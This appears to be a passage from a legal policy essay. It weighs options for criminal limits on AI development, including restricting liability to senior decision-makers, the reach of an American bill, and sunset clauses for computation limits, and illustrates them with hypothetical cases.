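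A second possibility is to punish only senior people. The British draft makes seniority a factor in sentencing, and clause 17(5) defines a senior decision-maker as a director or anyone with a significant role in managing a substantial part of the activity. Parliament could move that definition into the offense. The engineer would probably be safe, since she takes instructions from others. The chief executive would remain liable and could not blame a junior employee for a decision he had made himself.

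The student might still be liable, because she manages the whole of her own project and is therefore arguably its senior decision-maker under clause 17(5). The American bill might produce the same result, since its prison terms would reportedly apply to people outside companies as well as to company decision-makers. A student working alone could go to prison while a junior engineer at a company escaped liability. To protect the student, legislators would have to require both seniority and a minimum project size.

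They could also limit the offense to a fixed period. The testing program in S. 2938 would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Congress Docket. A computation limit should probably expire much sooner, because by the estimates above, a number chosen today may be badly out of date in two years. Scher and colleagues would let an official change their limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governments in charge approved it. Parliament could require ministers to justify the number every year and to give notice before applying a lower limit to runs already under way.

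The chief executive would lose time and money under a temporary limit, but he could save his unfinished model and resume later. The engineer would have more reason to complain, because criminals looking for the same flaws would not stop work for five years. A five-year ban on automated research could outlast the student's doctorate. She could not safely break the ban in its final week either, because under the Interpretation Act 1978 prosecutors could normally still charge her after it expired.
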